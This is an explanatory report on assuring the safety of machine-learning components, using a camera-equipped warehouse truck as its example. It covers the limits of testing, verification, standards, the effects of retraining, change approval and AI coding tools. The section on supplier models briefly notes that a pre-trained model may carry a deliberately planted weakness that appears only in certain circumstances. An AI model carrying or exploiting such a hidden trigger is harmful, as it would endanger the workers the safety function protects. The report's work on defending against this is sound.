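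According to 2022 figures from Adler and Klaes, networks for common classification tasks generally misclassify between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs, depending on the task. Even if the network missed only 1 person in 1,000, the truck would have a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. Several images of each person would help, because the truck only has to detect the person in one of the early ones. However, consecutive images of someone crouching in shadow are nearly identical, so a network that misses the person in the first may well miss them in the rest.

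Researchers also disagree about whether these numbers apply. Adler and Klaes note that standards use the probability targets only for random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic. Braband and Schäbe would still count the network's errors towards the truck's limit on random failures. If the camera, computer and brakes already used 40 per cent of that limit, the network would have 0.6 failures per million hours left, and the failure-free test would grow to 5 million hours. Counting the errors this way seems reasonable as long as everyone remembers that the randomness comes from the network's surroundings. A fixed network always gives essentially the same answer to the same picture, but chance largely determines what passes in front of the camera, so the failure rate depends on the warehouse as well as the network.

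### Earlier arguments about the limits of testing

Engineers knew about these limits long before they put neural networks in trucks. In 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argued that no statistical method could establish the reliability needed in software on which lives depend. Standard testing takes far too long. For one failure per billion hours, a common figure in civil aviation, the formula above gives 3 billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years on one computer.

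Reliability growth models use the times between failures to predict how reliable a program will become as programmers correct its faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models also need excessive testing.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. But if 1 per cent of one version's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together once in 100,000 uses, ten times as often. To rule this out by testing, engineers need about 3 million uses without a joint failure, as many as they would need if they tested the pair without assuming independence. Butler and Finelli's companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, adds that subjective arguments for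 independence are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran a million tests on them. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

This matters for the truck because Morikawa and Matsubara suggest, as one possible safety design, using three or more different networks trained by different teams on different data. That should help, but the networks may still make errors on the same images. TR 5469 notes that images altered to cause errors in one network often cause errors in networks with other designs.

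Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through belief. As Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later recalled, the immediate trigger was a requirement for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a failure-free test should give someone who starts with almost no information. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

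$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. An engineer who expects it to last a million hours must have had nearly all that confidence before the test.

Confidence in a system could come from testing, from the system's structure, or from good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini examined all three and found that each has limits. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but not one strong enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

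These arguments also apply to conventional software, so learned components don't explain every gap in the evidence. The truck's target is one failure per million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for an aircraft, and a large fleet can realistically collect useful evidence about it. But a conventional truck also has readable code and traceable requirements to support the claim that it meets the target, while a truck with a learned component has to rely more on testing or somebody's judgement.

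### Why experience gives less guidance

IEC 61508 lists relevant experience, novelty and knowledge of the technology among the factors organisations should weigh when judging competence. All three are harder to use for learned components.

Relevant experience is scarce because there are few precedents. In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no published complete safety argument for any AI application, and a year later Tambon and colleagues found no certification method for machine learning. Guidance has grown since then, but engineers can't learn from it what went wrong on a finished project. Tambon and colleagues also found that research on certification became common only after 2017, so an employer who asks for ten years of experience in this work would have few candidates.

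The technology is also new and changes quickly. TR 5469 warns that less mature technologies bring risks that are unknown or difficult to assess. An engineer who has spent five years with one type of network may know its weaknesses well, but a new type can have different ones. She may then have to relearn which images are likely to cause problems, although her general knowledge of data and testing will carry over.

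Long experience teaches engineers little without feedback on their decisions. An engineer who looks after a hundred trucks that only just meet SIL 2 would see only about nine dangerous failures in ten years, spread over perhaps 40 releases. That is too few for her to tell which of her release decisions were good.

#### When to trust expert intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues that a person could learn, and the person must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how firefighters and others make good decisions under pressure, agreed on both conditions. People can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions hold, so confidence is a poor guide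 to whether an intuition deserves trust.

Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can have real skill at some of their tasks but not others. The engineer who retrains the truck's network is a likely example. She learns each new version's average accuracy within hours, so after a few hundred attempts she may be very good at guessing what will improve it. She gets almost no feedback on rare misses. If she says that a version "feels safe", Lind should ask whether she means its average accuracy or its rare misses.

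#### How well safety experts agree

When feedback is missing, a company might check whether several experts agree, but other safety work shows that experts can disagree widely. In the European ASSURANCE project, which Lauridsen and colleagues summarised in 2002, several teams of experienced risk analysts studied the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude.

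Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander reviewed research from several disciplines in *Forecasts or Fortune-Telling* (2017) and concluded that expert judgements of risk may deserve special weight where people understand the system well and have plenty of collective experience of it. Judgements about rare or novel hazards do not meet this standard. A learned component that fails once in a million hours poses such a hazard, because its failures are rare and its design is new.

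Neither piece of work tested judgements about neural networks. Estimating a frequency is also harder than spotting a gap in a set of training pictures, and experts may agree well about such gaps. On this evidence, a company has good reason to use experts to find problems, but much less reason to accept their estimate of how often the truck will fail to detect someone.

### What engineers can prove about a network

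Mathematical proof could replace some of the missing evidence. Formal methods are techniques for proving that software has a stated property for every input in a given range, rather than testing it on examples. Terrier recalls that prominent researchers in 1979 expected program verification to fail, yet certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend formal methods. He expects they can become useful for AI too.

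The prospects for verifying a learned component depend on whether anyone can write down the property to be proved. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, is a favourable case. Researchers have built small neural networks for it whose inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. An engineer can state exactly what advice is wrong when the other aircraft is close and ahead. Terrier says that this kind of verification is achievable in theory but difficult because a computer has to consider a huge number of combinations. He also reports that engineers proved the safe operating range of a learned system that deals with broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms.

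Nobody has an equally exact definition of a person in a camera image. Engineers can instead try to prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not alter the result. For example, they might take one picture of a kneeling worker and prove that the network still detects him if every pixel becomes up to 2 per cent brighter or darker. This proof covers far more images than any test could, but they are all variations of one picture, so it does not show that the network will detect a worker kneeling at a different angle.

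The tools for such proofs are improving. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2024), by Christopher Brix and colleagues, describes the fifth round of an annual competition, in which eight teams tried to prove or disprove properties of networks within a time limit. Faster tools will let engineers verify larger networks and more pictures. But they will not provide the missing definition of a person, so the engineer still has to judge whether the chosen pictures and changes are the ones that matter.

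### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much influence they have on safety and by how well existing methods apply to the technology. The usage levels run from A to D:

| Usage level | Use of AI | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The network decides whether to brake |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without making such decisions | A network checks the camera for faults |
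| B1 and B2 | Only during development, with or without automated decisions in the resulting function | A tool helps engineers write the brake program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner steers trucks away from busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it so that it cannot affect it | A network counts pallets |

The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, they need additional methods to reduce risk enough. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when TR 5469 came out. One network can contain parts from different classes. The software library that performs its calculations may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

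The truck's network is at usage level A1. Its class, II or III, depends on whether its developers can find enough additional evidence, so someone has to make a difficult judgement before the classification is useful. TR 5469 describes two general ways to get that evidence. Engineers can try to extract an understandable account of the model's behaviour, which is usually harder, or they can assess the risk indirectly from how people built and tested the system.

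A technical report gives information and cannot impose requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for using AI within safety functions, protecting AI systems with conventional safety functions, and using AI to develop safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. *Artificial Intelligence*, the ISO/IEC catalogue entry for Part 3, shows that the comment period on a draft closed on 10 April 2026. The catalogue entries still list Parts 1 and 3 as unpublished projects.

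Autonomous mobile robots, such as those used in warehouses, are among the reasons for this work. BSI, the British standards body, says they are a safety-critical use of AI that is already starting, and that existing general standards do not cover this use comprehensively.

### Can competence stand in for evidence?

Adler and Klaes think the SIL tables are a poor basis for learned components and propose assurance cases instead. An assurance case is an argument, supported by evidence and stated assumptions, that a claim about a system is true. Most engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Adler and Klaes presented the idea at a workshop with people from industry, accident insurance and standardisation.

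Part of Adler and Klaes's argument is that the existing tables rest on unstated assumptions. An engineer who follows a table implicitly argues that the chosen techniques make the system safe enough. Whoever wrote the table assumed fairly simple safety functions, and nobody checks that assumption for each product. A safety case makes such assumptions explicit. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers by their warmth. The camera works only if their clothing lets enough heat through, so the site may have to restrict what workers wear. No table lists this assumption, but a skilled engineer can find it and a skilled assessor can challenge it.

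They also see a drawback in relying on simple protection. A conventional emergency stop reacts the same way in every situation, so it often interrupts work unnecessarily. A more capable function could steer the machine around a person or slow it only when someone is near. Refusing to trust any learned component would mean giving up these benefits, some of which could also improve safety.

The opposing argument is that a safety case can only organise evidence that already exists. Suppose the truck's safety case states that the training pictures cover all the ways in which people appear in warehouses, and the only support is that three experienced engineers agree. The safety case makes this gap in the evidence easy to see, which is valuable, but does not fill it. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows how much depends on such a statement when the test is short. Littlewood's *The Problems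 of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that science can justify only relatively modest claims about software in general.

On this view, designers should change the system until the available evidence is sufficient. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can verify a life-critical aircraft computer system only if they design it with verification in mind and keep the interactions between its parts few and simple. For learned components, Morikawa and Matsubara describe a monitor outside the network that detects a dangerous situation and brings the system to a safe state. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, it takes over the original safety integrity level (SIL), and the network no longer counts as safety-related.

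For the truck, the monitor could be the laser scanner from the conventional version. The network would recognise people from a distance and slow the truck early. The scanner would cut the drive and stop the truck for anything inside the fixed zone, including a person the network had missed. The scanner would not need to recognise people, which is the difficult part, because it can stop for pallets and people alike.

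However, the scanner may see only a flat slice of the aisle near the floor, so it could miss a worker who leans out from a shelf above that slice. It also brings back the unnecessary stops that the camera was meant to avoid. A low speed limit is even simpler, but slowing a truck from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second increases its travel time along a 60-metre aisle from 40 seconds to two minutes. Some functions have no simple substitute because stopping is not safe for every machine.

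The two sides disagree more about what competent people should be allowed to decide than about how valuable they are. Supporters of safety cases also want evidence and can include a monitor in the argument. Those who prefer monitors still need a competent person to work out what the scanner cannot detect. The disagreement is sharpest when the evidence supports a rate of one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours and an expert is confident that the true rate is one in a million. Experts rarely get feedback on such estimates, so the company should not accept the lower rate just because the expert is confident in it.

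The expert's knowledge can help in deciding which encounters to stage, finding where the scanner is blind and judging when to refuse a release. If the scanner carried the SIL 2 function, Keller could calculate the stopping distance again and Lind could read the program that applies the brakes. The engineer who retrains the network would still need to be good at her job, but most of her mistakes would delay the warehouse's work rather than injure someone.

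## Changing and maintaining a trained model

A trained model needs maintenance even when its software hasn't changed, because its output depends on the images it receives. Suppose the warehouse truck has no scanner and relies on its camera and network to stop for people. The company replaces its yellow lamps with white LED lamps, and a technician fits a new camera to one truck after a collision. A week later, that truck brakes so late for a kneeling worker that it stops just short of him.

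The manufacturer now has to find the cause, correct it, retest the truck and decide whether to release the correction to the whole fleet. Several people share this work, and each can make a mistake by doing something that would be reasonable with conventional software.

### Noticing a problem

This problem was easy to detect because the supervisor saw the late stop and reported it. If the worker had stepped aside in time, perhaps nobody would have noticed the late stop. An engineer at the manufacturer therefore has to look for drift, a change over time in the data a learned component receives. Drift can degrade the component's performance.

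The causes range from large changes in how a plant operates to the slow wear of a sensor, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). A trained model's performance also depends on how often each situation occurs, because training tends to make the model best at the situations most common in its data. If the warehouse moves its fastest-selling goods to the bottom shelves, workers will crouch more often, even though the lamps, camera and network stay the same.

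An engineer with conventional training would probably look for error codes and failed self-tests. A network that fails to detect a person produces neither, because the computer has done every calculation correctly and still reached the wrong answer. Some networks give a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard advises against relying on these scores in operation because there is little evidence of how they relate to the chance of being right. A fall in the average score may therefore not mean that the network is making more mistakes.

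The engineer could ask people to check a random sample of images from the trucks, but she would need a very large sample. If 2 per cent of images show a person and the network misses 1 per cent of those people, 1,000 images contain about 20 people and 0.2 misses. She would find more misses by choosing images taken just before sudden stops or reported near misses, or in places where another truck detected someone, but she couldn't use that sample to estimate how often the network fails in general.

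### Finding the cause

The technician and the engineer have to investigate the late stop together, because the cause could be physical. The new camera has the same connector and the same number of pixels as the old one, and its picture looks sharp on the technician's screen. However, its lens covers an angle of 90 degrees instead of 60, so everything looks smaller. A person five metres away now takes up as much of the picture as someone at this distance did before:

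$$d = 5 \times \frac{\tan 45^\circ}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 8.7\text{ metres}$$

The network may therefore not detect the person until the truck is much closer. A technician could easily accept this camera as an equivalent part because he has no trouble recognising a kneeling worker through either lens, but that is poor evidence that the network can do the same.

Even the right camera can cause problems if a technician fits it incorrectly. If it points two degrees too high, the bottom of the picture rises by about 17 centimetres at a distance of five metres, which may cut off part of someone crouching. Exposure, colour and image compression can also change the network's input, though the technician may think of them as matters of picture quality. The technician doesn't need to know how to train a network, but does need to know which properties of the camera belong to the safety function, what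 tolerances apply and when to call the engineer. The engineer has to provide this information in writing, because the technician can't work it out from the camera.

The lamps complicate the investigation. Suppose the team drives the truck towards a kneeling dummy 50 times with each combination of camera and lamps, using an aisle that still has the old lamps for the old-lamp runs. The truck brakes late once with only the new camera, once with only the new lamps and 12 times with both. An engineer who tested one change at a time would probably have concluded that neither change was at fault. The engineer needs to consider combinations of changes, and to recognise that one late stop in 50 is too few to attribute to any cause.

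The next decision is whether to repair the truck or retrain the network. Fitting the specified camera restores the camera conditions for which the manufacturer justified the truck's safety. Retraining the network to cope with a badly chosen lens would put every other truck at risk to solve a problem on one. However, the warehouse will keep its LED lamps, and other customers are likely to buy similar ones. The manufacturer therefore replaces the camera and decides to retrain the network with pictures taken under LED lamps.

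The trucks need a safe way to work while the model is being retrained. Slowing them from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second, with the delay and braking from the earlier example, would cut the stopping distance from 1.35 to 0.49 metres. An engineer can check this change by conventional means. If the evidence did not show that the lower speed was safe enough, the company would have to take the trucks out of service.

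### Why retraining differs from a bug fix

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has published a detailed account of the difference. Adelard, a safety consultancy owned by NCC Group, wrote it under contract and completed the final version, dated 4 March 2026. The account is advice to ONR, and nuclear operators do not have to follow it.

When a programmer fixes a bug in the scanner program, she changes a few lines and can trace which other parts of the program use them. She tests the fix and reruns the tests for the affected parts. The fix may still cause a new fault, but she has good reason to expect most of the program to behave as before.

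Retraining can change the network's answer to any picture. Adelard considers the effects infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models, and warns that they may have no apparent connection with the change in the data. Even training on the same pictures in a different order can produce a noticeably different network. The engineer should therefore expect each new version to remove some errors and introduce others.

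Adelard concludes that any change to the training data, the algorithm or the training process will probably mean revalidating the whole model. Updates will also take longer than those for conventional software, where a team can often test a small correction in isolation. Adelard suggests that companies consider this when they first develop a system. For some uses, they may be able to maintain the system only if its surroundings hardly ever change.

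The engineer also needs to be able to reproduce the version she releases. This depends as much on the data and the training process as on the program code, though someone used to conventional software would keep only the code. The IET extends configuration management, the controlled recording of every version of every part, to hardware, data, algorithm development, third-party code and AI tools. If a worker reports a miss two years later, the engineer can use these records to find out exactly which pictures went into that version.

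### Impact analysis and new test images

The engineer now writes an impact analysis, and another person competent in this kind of work checks it. With conventional training, even if she has only added pictures taken under LED lamps, the new version could behave differently everywhere, so it would be wrong to limit retesting to the aisles with those lamps.

Even if every change to the network means testing all of it again, an impact analysis still matters for everything around the network. For example, a larger network may take 0.1 seconds longer to process each picture, and a truck at full speed travels another 15 centimetres in that time. The new version may also run on trucks with an older camera or in warehouses that still have yellow lamps. The engineer has to list these differences and decide which could affect the stop function.

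She also has to check whether the old test images are still suitable. If all of them come from aisles with yellow lamps, repeating the full test won't show how the model performs under LED lighting. Adelard warns that a change in the operating environment, or in another component, can make both training and test data less applicable.

New test images have to stay separate from the training images. Suppose the new version misses six people in the test, so the engineer adds those six pictures to the training data and trains again. If the next version passes the same test, this mainly shows that it can recognise pictures it has already seen. She needs new pictures of similar situations to find out whether she has solved the problem.

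### Two versions with the same score

Suppose the old and new versions each make 100 errors on the same 10,000 test images. Both have an accuracy of 99 per cent, so a manager who compares only this number would conclude that the update is harmless. The engineer compares the answers image by image and finds that the new version corrects 60 old errors and adds 60 new ones:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
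|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,840 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 40 |

The two versions share only 40 errors, so 60 per cent of the new version's errors are regressions, cases the old version handled correctly.

Whether this matters depends on what the errors are. If the 60 corrected errors were unnecessary stops for pallets and the 60 new ones are failures to detect people, the update makes the truck more dangerous. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because it counts both kinds of error equally.

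The errors may also be concentrated in one group of people. Suppose every error is a missed person and 500 of the images show someone crouching. The old version missed five of these people. The new version misses the same five and another 45, which raises the miss rate for crouching people from 1 to 10 per cent. For everyone else, the rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. In a warehouse where 30 per cent of the people in a truck's path are crouching, the new version would miss about 3.4 per cent of people overall, compared with 1 per cent for the old one.

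The engineer has to be careful with small groups, however. Suppose she divides the images into 50 groups and finds that the two versions differ on three images in each. Even if neither version is better, there is a one in eight chance that all three changes in a given group are for the worse, so she should expect about six such groups by luck alone. But 45 changes for the worse and none for the better among crouching people are almost impossible to explain as luck. A competent engineer would collect more images of the doubtful groups before drawing a conclusion.

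#### Measured regressions

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images but differed much more on some sets of images that the researchers had degraded, for instance by making them coarser. A network's accuracy on standard tests may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on images from a worn camera.

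Srivastava and colleagues (2020) compared older and newer versions of models in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. The newer versions made new errors even when the data had not changed, because training involves randomness. Adding large amounts of data with noisy labels often raised accuracy but also caused many errors that the older version had not made.

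Engineers can reduce these regressions. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues gave extra weight during training to images that the old version had classified correctly, which reduced new errors but did not eliminate them. None of these studies tested a safety function, so they cannot show how often a retrained truck would fail to detect a person. But they support Adelard's main point, which Adelard bases on how training works rather than on its own measurements.

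### Which changes need fresh approval

The engineer should not approve her own update, because she has a stake in the months of work behind it. The approver has to decide whether the benefit to some people justifies a new danger to others, and whether the test was good enough to reveal that danger. It helps if the company sets limits before the test, such as a maximum miss rate for crouching people, because without them it is easy to find a reason to accept the latest result.

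Someone also has to decide whether the company can approve a change to the model on its own or needs outside approval. Functional safety standards, medical device rules and EU law on AI differ on this.

#### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 requires an authorised request before any modification starts. The request must state the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. A competent person then analyses the impact on functional safety. If the change would affect functional safety, the team must return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the work from there. For example, correcting a program might mean returning to coding, while a decision to carry heavier pallets would mean returning to the safety requirements.

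The general competence requirement covers everyone in this process, including the person who authorises the change. For changes to a complete safety-related system, the standard also calls for at least the level of expertise used in the original development. A company can easily overlook this when it moves its best engineers to a new product and leaves the updates to a junior team.

Retraining a network usually means returning to data preparation and repeating every stage after it. The person who approves the change therefore has to know enough about training to reject an impact analysis that lists one changed file and recommends a few tests. A good manager of conventional software might find such an analysis convincing.

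#### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its software often would therefore have to apply often. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying each time.

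Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It should also set out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and install the update, with acceptance criteria for the tests. The plan should assess the benefits and risks of these changes, including how the changes could affect one another. An update that fails the criteria is outside the plan, so the manufacturer can't release it under the earlier approval.

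A similar plan for the truck might allow retraining with pictures from new indoor warehouses, using the same camera and network design. It could require that the new version perform no worse for any of 12 listed groups of people and working positions. A new lens or use in an outdoor yard would need a separate decision.

These plans move much of the judgement earlier. The people who write and review a plan must foresee how a future update could go wrong, which is harder than examining an existing one. The person who later approves an update has a narrower job, but must still recognise when a change falls outside the plan. The FDA does not require a special licence for any of these people. Its quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require people whose work affects product quality to be competent through suitable education, training,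 skills and experience.

#### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system that has already had one. A modification is substantial if it occurs after the system is on the market or in use, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count. This is similar to an FDA plan, though the Act relies on the original conformity assessment.

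This definition is hard to apply to a retrained network because the engineer often can't tell whether an update affects compliance until she has tested it. The company may therefore have to decide whether the change is legally substantial at the end of the work. The provider usually makes that decision first and has a financial reason to call the change minor. The Act requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications and to define their staff's responsibilities, but it does not specify a qualification for the person who decides that a change is not substantial.

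The rules also affect customers. A warehouse company that substantially modified a high-risk system, for example by retraining it for a new purpose, would become its provider and take on the provider's duties. An employee who retrained the system on a few thousand local pictures could bring this about without realising it.

The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products that other EU laws cover, according to *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) by the Irish law firm Matheson. The same amendments exclude machinery, so the EU's Machinery Regulation will probably matter more for the truck. That regulation applies from January 2027, and its own definition of substantial modification covers both digital and physical changes. It focuses on unplanned changes that create a new hazard or increase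 a risk and therefore require certain further protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

In all of these systems, someone has to judge whether the earlier evidence covers a change. None prescribes a particular test of whether that person understands retraining, so the employer has to assess this.

### Releasing the new version

The technician installs the approved version and checks that it matches the truck's camera and computer. He should also confirm the camera's alignment and settings, because the test results apply only to that combination. A conventionally trained technician might skip these checks once the screen shows the correct version number. The technician should also know how to restore the old version, and that doing so is not always safe. For example, the old version has a known problem once the warehouse has changed its lamps.

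Releasing the update to a few trucks first is sensible. A two-week trial can reveal a wrong camera setting or frequent unnecessary stops, but the approver should not treat it as evidence about rare misses, because that would take far more failure-free testing.

The people who work with the trucks also need to know what has changed. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that when people make decisions with advice from an AI system, updating it to a more accurate version could make the person and the system perform worse together, because the new version made errors in situations where people had learned to trust it. If tests show that an updated truck may respond differently to someone crouching, the warehouse staff need to be told that, rather than just given a note saying "improved detection".

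### Maintenance licences in aviation

Aviation has stricter rules than most industries about who may return equipment to service. The European Commission's (2014) regulation on continuing airworthiness defines "certifying staff" as the people responsible for releasing an aircraft or component after maintenance. Its annex Part-66 sets out the licence they need.

For example, an applicant for the B2 licence, which covers avionics and electrical systems, must pass examinations and gain practical experience. The experience requirement is five years for someone without relevant technical training, or two years after an approved course. To release an airliner, the licence holder also needs a rating for that type of aircraft and an authorisation from their maintenance organisation. They must also have worked under the licence for at least six months in the previous two years, or have again met the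 requirements for its privileges.

These rules separate maintenance from design. Certifying staff can confirm that a technician has fitted an approved part correctly or loaded the approved software. They can't accept a different lens or approve a retrained network, because those are design changes that need approval through a different process. This separation would probably have prevented the mistake with the truck's camera, as long as whoever approved replacement parts understood the network's requirements.

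Air traffic safety electronics personnel maintain the radar, radio and navigation equipment that air traffic controllers use, and return it to operation after repairs. EU law requires their employer to train them in stages, assess their competence before they work independently and keep reassessing it, but does not require them to hold a licence like the one under Part-66. This arrangement is close to a competence management system under IEC 61508. An employer can add a course on trained models quickly, whereas changing a licence syllabus takes legislation. The advantage of a licence is that an employer in another country knows what the holder had to do to get it.

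#### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started to adapt its rules to AI. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets general specifications for AI in aviation and was open for comment from November 2025 to March 2026, according to EASA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that learning in certified settings has to take place offline and that organisations introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. They also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

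EASA wants the industry and the authorities to develop the necessary expertise, and it wants operators to understand a system's limits well enough to intervene safely. These expectations are general, and EASA leaves detailed changes to the rules for particular groups of staff to a second proposal. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this work, lists the regulations on aircraft maintenance and air traffic services among those EASA intends to amend. The groups it lists as affected include maintenance organisations and the schools that train their staff.

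*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published it or responded to comments on the first. EASA (2026) had published a new draft of its technical guidance in June, which covers more kinds of AI, including advanced automation that may work without a person present. The draft is a concept paper and does not change anyone's licence.

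The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose inputs and decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, including in maintenance. If regulators took this view, fewer technicians would have to maintain trained models. EASA's approach would allow some of these models within set limits, so it depends more on organisations having people who can notice when a model's performance has changed.

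### Owners who depend on a supplier's model

The warehouse company did not train the network and may never see the training data. The truck manufacturer could be in a similar position. According to Adelard, most commercial uses of machine learning start from a pre-trained model, which developers then train further with their own data. Such a model can perform better than one a small team could build alone. But its origins may be unclear, and somebody could have introduced a weakness, by accident or on purpose, that appears only in certain circumstances. Adelard thinks the benefits can outweigh these risks in many applications, particularly lower-hazard ones, if buyers get enough detail about the training data and the conditions the model was meant for.

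HSE's advice to keep enough knowledge in-house to oversee outsourced safety work applies here too. The warehouse company needs someone who can question the supplier's claims and persuade managers to refuse an update when the answers are poor, but it doesn't need someone who can train a network.

This person should, for instance, understand what the supplier has measured. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people, and the network reports a person 904 times, 900 of them correctly. The supplier can truthfully advertise a precision of 99.6 per cent, which is the share of detections that are correct. But the network missed 100 people, so its recall, the share of people it detects, is only 90 per cent. The truck could hit a person the network misses, whereas a false detection makes it stop unnecessarily. A buyer who doesn't ask which measure the 99.6 per cent refers to could therefore accept a dangerous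 truck.

Before accepting an update, the buyer's expert should be able to get clear answers to questions like these:

- What changed in the data, the network or the camera settings, and why?
- Which people did the old version detect that the new one misses?
- Did the test include lighting, clothing and working positions like those in this warehouse?
- Which cameras and replacement parts do the results cover?
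- How can the company return to the old version, and for how long will the supplier support it?

If the supplier can install updates remotely without notice, the expert may find out about a new version only after the system behaves differently. The contract should therefore give the company the right to be notified in advance, to see a comparison of the versions, and to postpone an update. Postponing can also be risky, for example if the update fixes a serious security weakness, so the expert has to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of waiting.

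Some suppliers will refuse to disclose their data for commercial reasons. The company can still stage its own encounters between the truck and people, using its own lamps, shelves and work clothes. A few hundred encounters can't show that misses are rare enough, but they can show, for example, that the truck regularly overlooks people in the company's dark blue winter jackets. The supplier might not have found this because nobody there knew about the jackets. Small companies may have to hire an adviser to run these tests, but someone inside the company must still notice when the lamps or jackets change and call the adviser back.

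### AI tools in safety software engineering

Engineers also use AI tools to change conventional safety software. Suppose Keller, who maintains the laser scanner version of the truck, asks an AI coding assistant to lengthen its detection zone for heavier pallets. Unlike a learned component, the resulting program is ordinary code that she and Lind can read, so most of the conventional evidence is still available. The danger is that she accepts a change she would have questioned if a colleague had written it.

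For example, the assistant might calculate the new stopping distance correctly but leave the delay at 0.4 seconds, although a new scanner takes 0.6 seconds to respond. At 1.5 metres per second, the truck would travel 30 centimetres further than the program allows for. The code could be tidy and well commented, and could pass every test that uses the old delay. Adelard warns that generative AI can produce output that is plausible and wrong. Keller has to know how the scanner works to find this error, and skill in using the assistant would not help her.

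A draft amendment to the European railway standard EN 50716, published in April 2026 as CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, would add guidance on such tools but no new technical requirements. National committees had until 26 June to comment. The draft lists possible uses, such as generating code from written specifications, creating test cases and comparing test results with expected ones. It also clarifies that the standard's table of techniques for designing software that runs on the train does not apply directly to the tools engineers use to write that software.

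The standard's existing rules for tools still apply, and they depend on how much harm a tool's mistakes can do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, produces nothing that can end up in the running program. A T2 tool helps with testing or checking, so it may fail to reveal a fault but can't introduce one into the program. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can become part of the program. CENELEC notes that tools in any of these classes can include AI. One assistant may do work in several classes on the same day, so Keller has to recognise when she has moved from tidying a document to generating code for the brakes.

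A cloud-based assistant may give a different answer next month because its owner has updated the model without warning. The CENELEC draft therefore suggests recording the versions of the models and data behind a tool, with the vendor's help if necessary, and considering local copies in case the tool disappears. Keller can keep the generated program itself, so she may never need to generate it again. If somebody discovers that one version of the assistant often made a certain mistake, she can use the version record to find everything that version wrote.

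The amendment's guidance also covers user competence, the checking of output and the independence of roles. Independence needs particular care with these tools. Railway rules already prevent the person who wrote a safety-critical component from testing it. But if Keller uses the assistant to write the program and a colleague asks the same assistant for the tests, the program and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, even though two people were involved. The colleague should work out from the safety requirement what the truck must do before looking at the suggested tests.

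These tools are worth allowing because an assistant can suggest test cases that Keller would not have thought of, or find a place where the program still uses the old stopping distance. The benefit depends on her still being able to do the work without the assistant. The company could therefore occasionally ask her to analyse a change on her own, before she sees the assistant's answer, and have Lind assess the result. The assessment would also show whether she is losing skills listed in her competence record.

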